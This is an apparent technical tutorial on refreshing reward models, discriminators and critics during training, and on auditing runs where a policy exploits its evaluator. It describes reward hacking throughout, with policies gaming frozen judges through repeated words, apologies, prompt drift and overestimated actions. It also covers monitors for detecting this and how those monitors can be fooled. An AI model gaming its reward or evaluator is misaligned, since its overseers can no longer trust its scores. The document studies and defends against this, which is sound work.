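A reward model needs refreshing less than a discriminator does, at least in principle. The correct discriminator score for an image of a dog depends on how often the generator makes dogs, but a person's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on the policy. A perfect reward model could therefore stay frozen, but real ones are accurate only near their training data and need refreshing as the policy moves away from it.

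A refreshed reward model still scores one response at a time, so it lacks the discriminator's protection against repetition. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write stories that a reward model would score highly. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

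### What happens when the reward model stays frozen

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, a reward predictor learned from the comparisons, and the agent maximized the predicted reward. The researchers normally collected new comparisons throughout training, but in one ablation they collected them only at the beginning, using each task's true reward in place of human raters.

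The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a predictor trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. The Atari results average just three runs, but the long rallies clearly show that the predictor had not learned the value of scoring.

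Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before a frozen reward model becomes unreliable. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked its score from the gold model.

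They measured the policy's movement by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which grows as the two policies' output probabilities diverge. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Further optimization starts to do harm at the point where each curve's slope is zero.

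| Method | Distance d at the peak | Distance at which the whole gain is gone | KL at that point, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α/β | 4 times |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) | 7.4 times |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

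A KL divergence penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a safe KL limit for one method does not carry over to the other.

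Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in quality mainly to two causes. The first is noise in the reward model's scores. If independent, normally distributed noise has the same variance as true quality, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. Such noise slows progress but never reverses it. The second cause, to which they mainly attribute the reversal, is that the policy leaves the region covered by the reward model's training data.

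However, a policy can exploit a frozen judge without producing strange outputs. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied an image generator that scores its own images with the part of the network that interprets images. They trained the generator against a frozen copy of that judge. In all five runs, the judge's score rose while the average score from three outside preference models fell. The generator also lost 7.6 points on GenEval, a benchmark not used in training.

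The images remained varied and typical of the original model's output, but they departed from the prompts. A cat faced the viewer instead of looking out of a window, and a van appeared in place of a white truck. A filter for unusual or broken images would have missed these errors. The rank correlation between the frozen judge's scores and the panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved further from its starting point.

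### Refreshing the reward model in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of refreshing. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Suppose a policy moves so far against one frozen reward model that it loses its whole gain. By this formula, refreshing the reward model once, halfway through, would leave the policy with 1.9 times the best gain possible without a refresh. Over the same total distance, going from two rounds to four adds only as much gain as going from one to two. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to hold only up to some number of rounds.

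Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. The policy was small, with 410 million parameters, as were the reward models, most of which had 70 million.

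Refreshing the reward model helped considerably. Beyond a KL of about 200, policies trained on the first reward model fell to negative gold scores, while fourth-round policies kept positive scores. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Using only the latest comparisons did worse, as did sampling from every round to keep the dataset the same size. Averaging the scores or weights of the old and new reward models did no better than using the newest model alone. Keeping all the comparisons helps partly because it makes the dataset larger.

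The policy's starting point mattered as much as the judge. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original policy at the start of each round. When they continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Refreshing the judge can correct it, but does not undo what the policy has already learned from the old one. Because of the resets, these runs also don't directly test Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that the policy keeps moving away from its starting point.

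Baldo and colleagues refresh much more often but leave the reward model itself unchanged. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response for the penalized habits, and each one it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. Both runs below lasted 200 steps.

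| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average benchmark score late in training | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The penalties lowered the reward-model score and raised the benchmark score in both tasks. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew to about 60% without penalties. With penalties, it grew at the same pace until one penalty explicitly covered that opening.

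The penalties also use the judgements of two more language models, so some of the gain may come from this extra information and not from the frequent updates. Baldo and colleagues tried retraining the reward model on the habits they had discovered instead, but this did not prevent reward hacking. Retraining on known exploits evidently leaves others that the policy can learn.

### Updating the judge at every training step

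*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removed the interval by updating the reward model at every policy step. The task was mathematics, where a program can often check the final answer against a reference. In a test, 96% of the answers the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers. *Cooper* therefore used it mainly to supply reliable examples of correct work.

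For each problem, the program picks a policy response it has confirmed as correct. A language model rewrites this response to end in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the new answer fails the check. The reward model then learns to score the correct version above the altered one. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters.

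| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 38.50% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.80% |
| Answer-checking program alone | 42.19% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 42.69% |

Training against the frozen reward model left the policy much worse than it was before training. In a similar experiment with a Qwen model, the average reward from the frozen judge jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 as accuracy on test problems collapsed. With an updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

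The policy could exploit the frozen judge but not the updated one, and accuracy on a fixed benchmark did not reveal this difference. The judge scored 89.4% before policy training and stayed within half a point of 89.7% while it was being updated.

The updated judge beat the answer-checking program by only half a point. These results show that reliable new labels can keep a judge usable, but where an answer-checking program exists, using it alone gives nearly all the benefit. They do not show how continuous updates would work in counselling or story writing, where no program can check whether a response is good.

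### Refreshing without outside evidence

Chen and Pan tested what happens when the judge changes without new ground truth. In one set of runs, the judge shared trainable weights with the generator. No gradient passed through the reward, so training never adjusted the judge directly to give higher scores. But every generator update changed the judge too, because it changed the shared weights.

Chen and Pan prepared pairs of good and bad images before training and had each judge score them at every checkpoint. The frozen judge's ranking score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630. The generator lost 9.4 points on GenEval with the shared judge and 7.6 with the frozen one. The gap between the judge's score and the panel's grew larger in all five shared runs than in any of the five frozen runs. If sharing made no difference, the chance of this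 result would be 1 in 252.

The main argument for freezing the judge is that it then gives the same output the same score throughout the run, so an auditor can test it once and compare scores from different dates. But the test covers only the outputs it contains. Chen and Pan's frozen judge ranked the prepared pairs equally well throughout, even as its agreement with the panel on the generator's new images fell to 0.18.

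They also tried refreshing the frozen judge every 2,000 steps, using new images that the judge itself had labelled. Each refresh temporarily brought its scores closer to the panel's, but the effect weakened. The highest correlation in each round fell from 0.50 in the first to 0.19 in the fifth. Labels produced by the judge repeat its mistakes, so training on them can adapt it to new kinds of images without correcting those mistakes.

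Their remedy combines a locked judge with a few outside scores. The judge follows the generator for the first 250 steps, and the program then locks a copy of the judge. From then on, the program compares the locked copy with the judge that is still changing. When the difference is among the largest quarter of recent values, it sends three of that step's twelve images to the outside panel, which works out to 1 image in 16 overall. On two benchmarks and two generators, the method beat an outside judge that scored every image. With 1 image in 32, it scored higher in all four comparisons, but the evidence supports only the conclusion that it was no worse.

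### Why a judge might need old outputs

A judge that trains only on the latest outputs can stop recognizing earlier faults. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look like photographs. They argued that the discriminator forgot old artefacts, which the network could then bring back.

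Their solution was a history buffer of earlier generated images. Half of the generated images in each discriminator batch came from this buffer and half from the current network. To test the results, they trained a second network to estimate where the eyes were looking and measured its error on real photographs.

| Images used to train the gaze estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Unedited computer-generated images | 11.2° |
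| Edited, discriminator without a history buffer | 12.2° |
| Edited, discriminator with a history buffer | 7.8° |

Without the buffer, the edited images were less useful than the unedited ones. This fits the forgetting explanation, but testing it directly would require saving faulty images from early in training and checking whether later discriminators still reject them. The discriminator in this experiment also updated less often than the image network, though the paper gives two image-network updates per discriminator update in one place and fifty in another. Old images may matter less when the discriminator updates more often.

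A history buffer also loses its old images over time. After each iteration, new images replace half a batch of randomly chosen old ones. If the buffer holds 100 batches, its images have a mean age of about 200 iterations, and only 0.7% are more than 1,000 iterations old, so a fault that disappeared 1,000 iterations ago has almost vanished from the buffer. A small permanent archive with images from every stage of training would avoid this.

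The penalty list of Baldo and colleagues retains information for even less time. The program drops a penalty as soon as no response in the sample triggers it, so the policy can return to the penalized habit. This risk is limited because another search for bad habits follows within five steps.

### How old samples can mislead a judge

Old samples can also destabilize training. In the Dirac-GAN, a generator at position θ and a straight-line discriminator with slope w circle around the correct solution, θ = 0. Suppose that a share s of the generated samples comes from a buffer whose average position h follows θ at rate τ:

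dθ/dt = −w/2

dw/dt = ((1 − s)θ + sh)/2

dh/dt = τ(θ − h)

Any share of old outputs above zero turns the circle into an outward spiral, because the discriminator responds partly to where the generator used to be. With s = 1/2 and a slow buffer, the spiral grows at a rate of about τ/2. The slope penalty discussed earlier can correct this. At τ = 0.01, a penalty strength ρ just above 0.01 is enough.

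The old samples don't help this discriminator. It is a straight line, so it cannot reject points on both sides of zero at once, and samples from the two sides partly cancel out. A history buffer is more promising when the discriminator has enough capacity to reject old and new faults at the same time.

Old samples also change a discriminator's ideal score. In the cats and dogs example, suppose the generator now produces the correct even split, but half of the generated samples used to train the discriminator date from when 60% of the generator's output was cats. The mixture is 55% cats, so the fitted discriminator scores cats at 0.48 and dogs at 0.53. These scores push an already correct generator towards producing too many dogs until the old samples leave the buffer.

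A critic with one-step targets avoids this error, and the PQN experiments and the analysis by Kumar, Dahan and colleagues both suggest that old data need not harm it. Targets that add up rewards over many steps give less protection because they include the results of the old policy's later actions. Without a correction, old data then pull the critic towards the value of the old policy.

An old comparison still shows which response a person preferred, so including it in a reward model's training data leaves the ideal score unchanged unless people's standards have changed. Experiments by Wolf and colleagues also support keeping every old comparison.

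### Choosing the schedule

The first decision is how far the policy may move before the next refresh. A limit on distance makes more sense than a fixed number of steps, because the same number of steps can change one policy much more than another. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the limit to the amount of preference data. In their model, true quality varies between responses with standard deviation σ, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. For a policy with a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in average quality cannot exceed

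σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit K should therefore grow roughly with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks exploitation. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about log 2 ≈ 0.69 more KL. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by just 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. A curve based on √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. For their smallest reward models, log M fitted about equally well. They optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting a fixed set of responses, and did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently than these methods, so the result can guide how the limit should grow with more data, but the starting value has to come from a pilot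 run.

The pilot should cover the whole interval between refreshes. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026) studies a related delay, in which an old copy of the policy generates the training data. With a refresh every 192 steps, one mathematics model trained normally until about 120 steps after the refresh, then began to degrade. Making the sampling less random delayed the degradation until about 180 steps. With a shorter interval, one run passed a refresh safely but degraded temporarily late in the next cycle. The same may happen with a judge that is refreshed at intervals, so one successful cycle is weak evidence that the interval is safe.

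If the policy has already exploited the old judge, training should restart from the original policy or from a checkpoint saved before quality began to fall. Results from Wolf and colleagues suggest that a new judge alone may not rescue the policy.

A reward model should by default be trained on all earlier comparisons plus the new ones, as long as the labelling standard has not changed. For a discriminator, half old samples is a reasonable first share to test, since both Shrivastava and colleagues and the language-model distillation work of Ma and colleagues used it. The buffer has to reach back far enough to include faults that might return. Towards the end of training, using a smaller share of old samples reduces how strongly they pull a correct generator away from its solution. If training starts to oscillate after the buffer is added, a stronger slope penalty or a smaller share is worth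 trying before a longer history.

Finally, each refresh needs new ground-truth labels for the current policy's outputs. These can come from people, a program that checks answers or an outside model whose errors differ from the judge's. The amounts in these experiments range from one image in 32 to labelled answers for 1,000 instructions per round, but none establishes a general minimum. High-scoring outputs should get extra labels because training reinforces them. A random sample is also necessary, since labelling only suspicious cases would bias the estimate of how often the judge is wrong. Some of the new labels should stay out of the judge's training set to test whether the refresh worked.

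Christiano and colleagues made the labelling rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so the predictor gets as many new comparisons between steps 1 million and 2 million as between steps 2 million and 4 million. This puts more labels early in training, when behaviour usually changes fastest, but a sudden change later would justify extra labels.

If no new ground truth is available, keeping the judge frozen and stopping policy training early is safer than refreshing the judge on its own labels.

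## Checking a run for lag and exploitation

Three faults can make the score rise while quality stays poor. The evaluator may lag behind the current policy. It may be too weak to represent its best response, however long it trains. Or it may fit its training data well but be wrong about the outputs the policy now produces. Changing the learning rates, update ratios or target speeds can correct only the first fault. An auditor can tell the faults apart by comparing the evaluator's scores with an outside measure, then refitting a copy of the evaluator with the policy frozen, then changing one setting at a time.

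### Step 1: Compare the score with an outside measure

Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimation in DDPG by comparing the critic's average value estimate over 10,000 states with an estimate of the true value. They estimated the true value by averaging the discounted returns from 1,000 episodes, run with the current policy from states in the replay buffer. They tracked both figures over a million training steps on Hopper and Walker2d. DDPG's critic clearly overestimated on both tasks, and training on the lower of two critics' values greatly reduced the bias.

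The returns have to use the critic's discount factor, or the two figures measure different things. At γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight, so longer episodes can be cut off there. Even then, 1,000 episodes can take 459,000 environment steps, almost half as many as TD3's full training run. The test is therefore practical mainly in simulators, and at a few checkpoints.

A critic's predictions can be accurate on average and still miss differences that matter to the policy. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested the critic of a 4-billion-parameter language model that was learning mathematics. To estimate the chance of success partway through a response, they stopped it at several points, sampled several continuations from the same policy at each point and averaged the final rewards. The chance of success often changed sharply within a response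 while the critic's predictions stayed almost flat. A check on response averages would have shown that the critic got better over training at telling successful responses from failures, but not that its predictions came to vary less within each response.

Li and colleagues attribute the flatness partly to training targets that give every token in a response the same final reward, and partly to near-identical updates from neighbouring tokens. Training the critic at only three well-separated points per response cut its squared error by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The true values still minimize the expected loss, so the flatness must come from limits on the data, the network or the optimization rather than from lag.

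Estimates from sampled continuations are also noisy. With 16 continuations and a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 0.125 at one point and 0.18 for the difference between two points, so a few large jumps are weak evidence.

Explained variance, a common training statistic, can be high even when the critic is bad. It equals 1 − Var(target − prediction)/Var(target), and a value near 1 normally indicates a close fit. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) saw it rise quickly towards 1 while policy training remained unstable. Their bootstrapped targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, which made the targets easy to fit. The researchers then measured explained variance against the observed rewards instead.

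That version still gives a perfect score of 1 to a critic whose values are all too high by the same amount. It also gives a correct critic less than 1 when outcomes are random. For example, if every response has a 50% chance of success, the correct prediction is always 0.5 and the explained variance is 0. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) also reports the signed bias, the critic's average value minus the average final reward, which reveals a constant offset.

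For a GAN, the equivalent check is to save images at several checkpoints, score them all with the same discriminator and compare the trend with FID. For a reward model, the outside measure can be human judgement or a second reward model not used in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two models' scores as the degree of over-optimization. Because the models may use different scales, it is safer to express each score in standard deviations of that model's scores for the starting policy. If the outside measure is a "gold" reward model, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), faults that both models share will not show up in the gap.

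### Step 2: Refit a copy of the evaluator

The refit test measures how much the evaluator would still change if the policy stopped moving:

1. Save the policy, the evaluator, any target copies and the optimizer state, then freeze the policy.
2. Generate new outputs from the frozen policy and keep some of them for testing only.
3. Continue training one copy of the evaluator on the kind of data the run already uses, and a second copy with the new outputs added. Keep the usual learning rate, because a lower one would reduce noise and could lower the loss without any lag.
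4. At intervals, record the held-out loss and the gradient that each copy would give the policy. The cosine of the angle between this gradient and the live evaluator's is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite.

If the first copy's held-out loss falls quickly, the evaluator was behind. The lag mattered little if the policy gradients before and after refitting have a cosine near 1, because the policy was already moving in the right direction for an up-to-date evaluator. In the earlier example of a straight-line critic frozen at θ = −1, refitting at θ = 0.5 gives a cosine of −1.

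If the held-out loss soon levels off at a high value, the evaluator lacks capacity or data. If the training loss keeps falling, more data should help. If both losses level off, a larger network is worth trying next, as Wu and colleagues' critic-size experiments suggest. Even a perfect evaluator has some loss when outcomes are random, so "high" means higher than the loss a larger evaluator reaches on the same data.

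If the evaluator's loss is low on the run's usual data but a gap from an outside check persists, this suggests errors that faster updates will not remove. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept apologizing until training collapsed. More training on the same comparisons would probably have preserved the mistake.

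Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured this third fault directly. They trained a TD3 agent to make a simulated dog walk and set aside 5% of its transitions as a validation set. They then reset the simulator to the states in that set, let the current policy choose the action and computed the critic's loss on the result. The loss was higher on the validation set than on the training data, which is ordinary overfitting, and higher still on the current policy's actions. Overestimation also grew as critic updates per environment step rose from 1 to 8 and 16, so the usual remedy for lag made this fault worse. Training stabilized when they replaced 5% of each batch with transitions that a learned model of the environment predicted for the current policy's actions.

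A copy that starts from the live evaluator's weights can inherit its errors. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues avoided this in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) by training new critics from scratch on independent data for policies saved during a run. They compared the estimates with three test episodes from each of 1,000 stored state–action pairs. The original critics overestimated, but the independent ones did not show the same bias, so the policies had exploited errors particular to the original critics and their data. The independent critics' squared error still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the data, so retraining from scratch does not make up for poor coverage.

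For a bootstrapping critic, the held-out loss can be misleading. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the Bellman error, the mismatch between a value and its bootstrapped target, is a poor guide to accuracy. At γ = 0.99, a constant mismatch can correspond to a value error 100 times as large. With finite data, a critic can have zero mismatch and still be wrong. The refit test should therefore also compare the critic's values with complete returns.

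Refitting on stored data takes no new environment steps, and 20,000 extra critic updates are only 2% of the updates in a million-step TD3 run. But if the refit is too short, the critic can appear to have leveled off when a slow target copy is holding it back. An unpenalized GAN discriminator's loss may never level off, so the direction of the gradient is a better guide than the loss.

### The duality gap

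For GANs, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, combine a refit of the discriminator with a refit of the generator. With V as the quantity that the discriminator D raises and the generator G lowers, the duality gap is

gap = max V(D′, G) − min V(D, G′)

where the maximum is over all discriminators D′ and the minimum over all generators G′. The gap is never negative, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Adding and subtracting the current value splits it into two parts:

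gap = [max V(D′, G) − V(D, G)] + [V(D, G) − min V(D, G′)]

The first bracket is how much the discriminator would improve if the generator were held fixed, so it measures lag in terms of the loss. The second is how much a generator could gain by exploiting the frozen discriminator.

The exact gap is impractical to compute, so Grnarova and colleagues estimate it by copying both networks and training each copy for a fixed number of steps against its frozen opponent. They use separate data for training the GAN, training the copies and calculating the estimate, so that a copy cannot score well just by memorizing its training examples.

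On artificial data made of separate clusters, the gap clearly distinguished successful runs from runs that had lost most of the clusters:

| Dataset | Stable run: gap, clusters covered | Unstable run: gap, clusters covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.04, 8 of 8 | 13, 2 of 8 |
| Spiral | 0.14, 20 of 20 | 1.22, 1 of 20 |
| Grid | 0.03, 25 of 25 | 12.09, 3 of 25 |

In another run, the gap stayed small until about 40,000 steps and then rose as the generator collapsed. When a generator ended up producing only one class of handwritten digit, the gap stayed steady above zero, so both its level and its trend matter.

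On CIFAR-10, the gap ranked four GAN variants in the same order as FID and took 27 seconds to compute, compared with 120 for FID. For the variant with an unregularized discriminator, however, the gap's correlation with FID was only 0.32, while the refitted discriminator's value alone, max V(D′, G), had a correlation of 0.88. Grnarova and colleagues suggest that the generator may have been improving while the discriminator got worse.

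The duality gap estimate can wrongly come out near zero. If training has stalled where the gradients vanish, the copies trained to compute the estimate will start there and stall too. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) reports near-zero estimates for GANs that had collapsed or diverged. Adding random noise to the copies' weights before training them raised the estimate for failed runs and left it close to zero for successful ones.

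A large gap can also be a false alarm. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, trained a GAN until it produced good images, then continued training only the generator. The generator's loss fell while its images got worse, so the second bracket was positive even though the GAN had been working well.

For the earlier quadratic f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/2, the duality gap at the solution is infinite because the generator can lower f without limit against a frozen discriminator. The proximal duality gap lets the discriminator respond to each trial generator, with a penalty of strength λ on the squared change in its output. If y is treated as that output, the proximal gap at the solution is zero for any λ up to 1/2. The first bracket is safer for diagnosing lag because it does not depend on what a generator could do to a frozen discriminator.

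With 400 training steps per copy and a check every 5,000 steps, a run of 100,000 steps needs 16,000 extra updates. If the GAN updates each network once per step, that is 8% more updates.

### Step 3: Change one setting at a time

The last step tests the diagnosis in training. Starting from one checkpoint, each branch changes a single setting, and one branch changes nothing. The three faults predict different effects on the gap between the score and the outside measure:

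| Change | Evaluator is behind | Evaluator is too weak | Evaluator is wrong where the policy goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evaluator updates, same kind of data | Gap shrinks | Little lasting change | No change, or gap grows |
| Slower policy | Gap shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Larger evaluator, same data | Little change | Gap shrinks | Little change |
| New ground truth on current outputs | Little change | Little change | Gap shrinks |

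After the same number of steps, the slower policy has moved less, so it has had less chance to exploit any kind of error. A fair comparison evaluates the branches after their policies have moved equally far, for example at the same KL divergence from the checkpoint. If the slower policy comes from a longer policy delay in TD3, τ also has to rise to keep the target lag unchanged.

This step uses the most compute. Four changes and a control, with three random seeds each and branches a quarter as long as the full run, take as much compute as 3.75 full runs. Step 2 can reduce this by ruling out some changes first.

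### An invented run

This example run and all its numbers are invented. A TD3-like agent learns to control a simulated robot with γ = 0.99. At three checkpoints, an auditor runs 1,000 episodes from the same starting states.

| Training step | Critic's average value | Average discounted return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 212 | 205 | 7 |
| 450,000 | 265 | 250 | 15 |
| 600,000 | 310 | 230 | 80 |

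The difference between value and return has a standard deviation of 95 across episodes, so the average difference has a standard error of 3. The last gap is therefore far too large to be noise. Between the last two checkpoints, the critic's score rose while the true return fell, so the actor is exploiting the critic.

For step 2, the auditor freezes the actor at step 600,000 and trains three other critics. Each error below is the average value minus the average return, first for actions stored in the buffer and then for actions the actor would choose now.

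| Critic | Error on stored actions | Error on the actor's actions | Cosine with the live critic's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live critic | 6 | 80 | 1 |
| Copy, 20,000 more updates on the buffer | 4 | 71 | 0.94 |
| Wider critic, fully trained on the buffer | 4 | 69 | 0.91 |
| Copy, 20,000 updates with new episodes added | 5 | 12 | −0.20 |

More training removes only 9 points of the 80-point error, and widening the network removes 2 more. Training on new episodes from the frozen actor reduces the error to 12 points and changes the gradient's direction by more than 90 degrees. The critic fits the buffer well but overrates actions that the actor has only recently started to choose. It seldom trains on the outcomes of those actions because the latest 10,000 transitions make up just 1.7% of the buffer.

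For step 3, the auditor resumes training from the checkpoint at step 450,000 and continues to step 600,000, using three seeds per setting. Values in both columns differ by about 8 between seeds.

| Change | Gap | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 232 |
| Twice as many critic updates | 91 | 221 |
| Wider critic | 75 | 235 |
| A quarter of each critic batch from the latest 20,000 transitions | 18 | 279 |

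Only the newer data closes the gap, as expected from the refit. From the first table alone, someone might have blamed lag and doubled the critic updates, which lowers the return in this run.

### Symptoms, tests and remedies

| Symptom | Likely fault | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss falls quickly in the refit and the gradient changes direction | Evaluator is behind | More evaluator updates on fresh batches shrink the outside gap | Higher update ratio, faster evaluator or slower policy |
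| The refit improves only slowly, over many half-lives of the target copy | Target lag | With the policy frozen, a larger τ speeds up the refit | Larger τ, with a watch for diverging values |
| Training and held-out loss both level off high | Evaluator is too weak | A larger evaluator does better on the same data | Larger or better-informed evaluator |
| Training loss falls but held-out loss does not | Too little data | More samples of the same kind lower the held-out loss | More data, or fewer updates per sample |
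| Low loss on stored data, large errors on current outputs | Evaluator is wrong where the policy goes | New ground truth on current outputs closes the gap | Train on that ground truth, and restart from before quality fell |
| Close fit to bootstrapped targets, poor fit to returns | The critic's errors are in its own targets | Explained variance and bias against observed returns | Complete or longer returns as targets |
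| Steady gap, but the evaluator still ranks outputs correctly | Constant offset | Rank correlation with the outside measure stays high | None needed for training |

Several rows can apply to one run. In the invented example, the evaluator also lagged slightly, but correcting the lag alone would have left most of the error.

### Monitoring between full checks

A monitor that needs less computation can help decide when to run a full check. *EvalStop* (2026) compares ways of stopping runs of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a shared computing platform. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were exploiting their reward model and ended 24.7% of the healthy ones. The loss levels off at a similar point in both kinds of run. A detector based on outside evaluations ended 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct. Stopping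 every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but ended 64.5% of the healthy runs, so the computing time saved is a poor measure of a monitor on its own.

The share of correct alarms also depends on how common exploitation is. If only 2% of runs exploit their judge, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly stops 1.5% of the others, 58% of its alarms will be correct. In that case, a stopped run should be given a refit test before anyone discards it.

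Other monitors test the evaluator itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled edits to the policy's outputs during training and check how the reward model's scores change. For instance, adding an apology to a correct answer should not raise its score. These tests need no new labels, but they can find only the weaknesses their designers thought to test for.

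The outside measure can also be exploited. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward-hacking detector, MOP, to decide when to stop training, and reports higher win rates than with a KL penalty. GPT-4 both judged those wins and identified the cases of hacking in the study, so both checks could miss a bad habit that GPT-4 rates highly.

Even an unbiased measure tends to overestimate a checkpoint's quality when it is also used to select that checkpoint. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the measure has independent, normally distributed noise, the highest-scoring one will score about 1.9 standard deviations of the noise above its true quality on average. The final quality estimate should therefore come from new test data, and preferably from a second measure that did not influence when training stopped.
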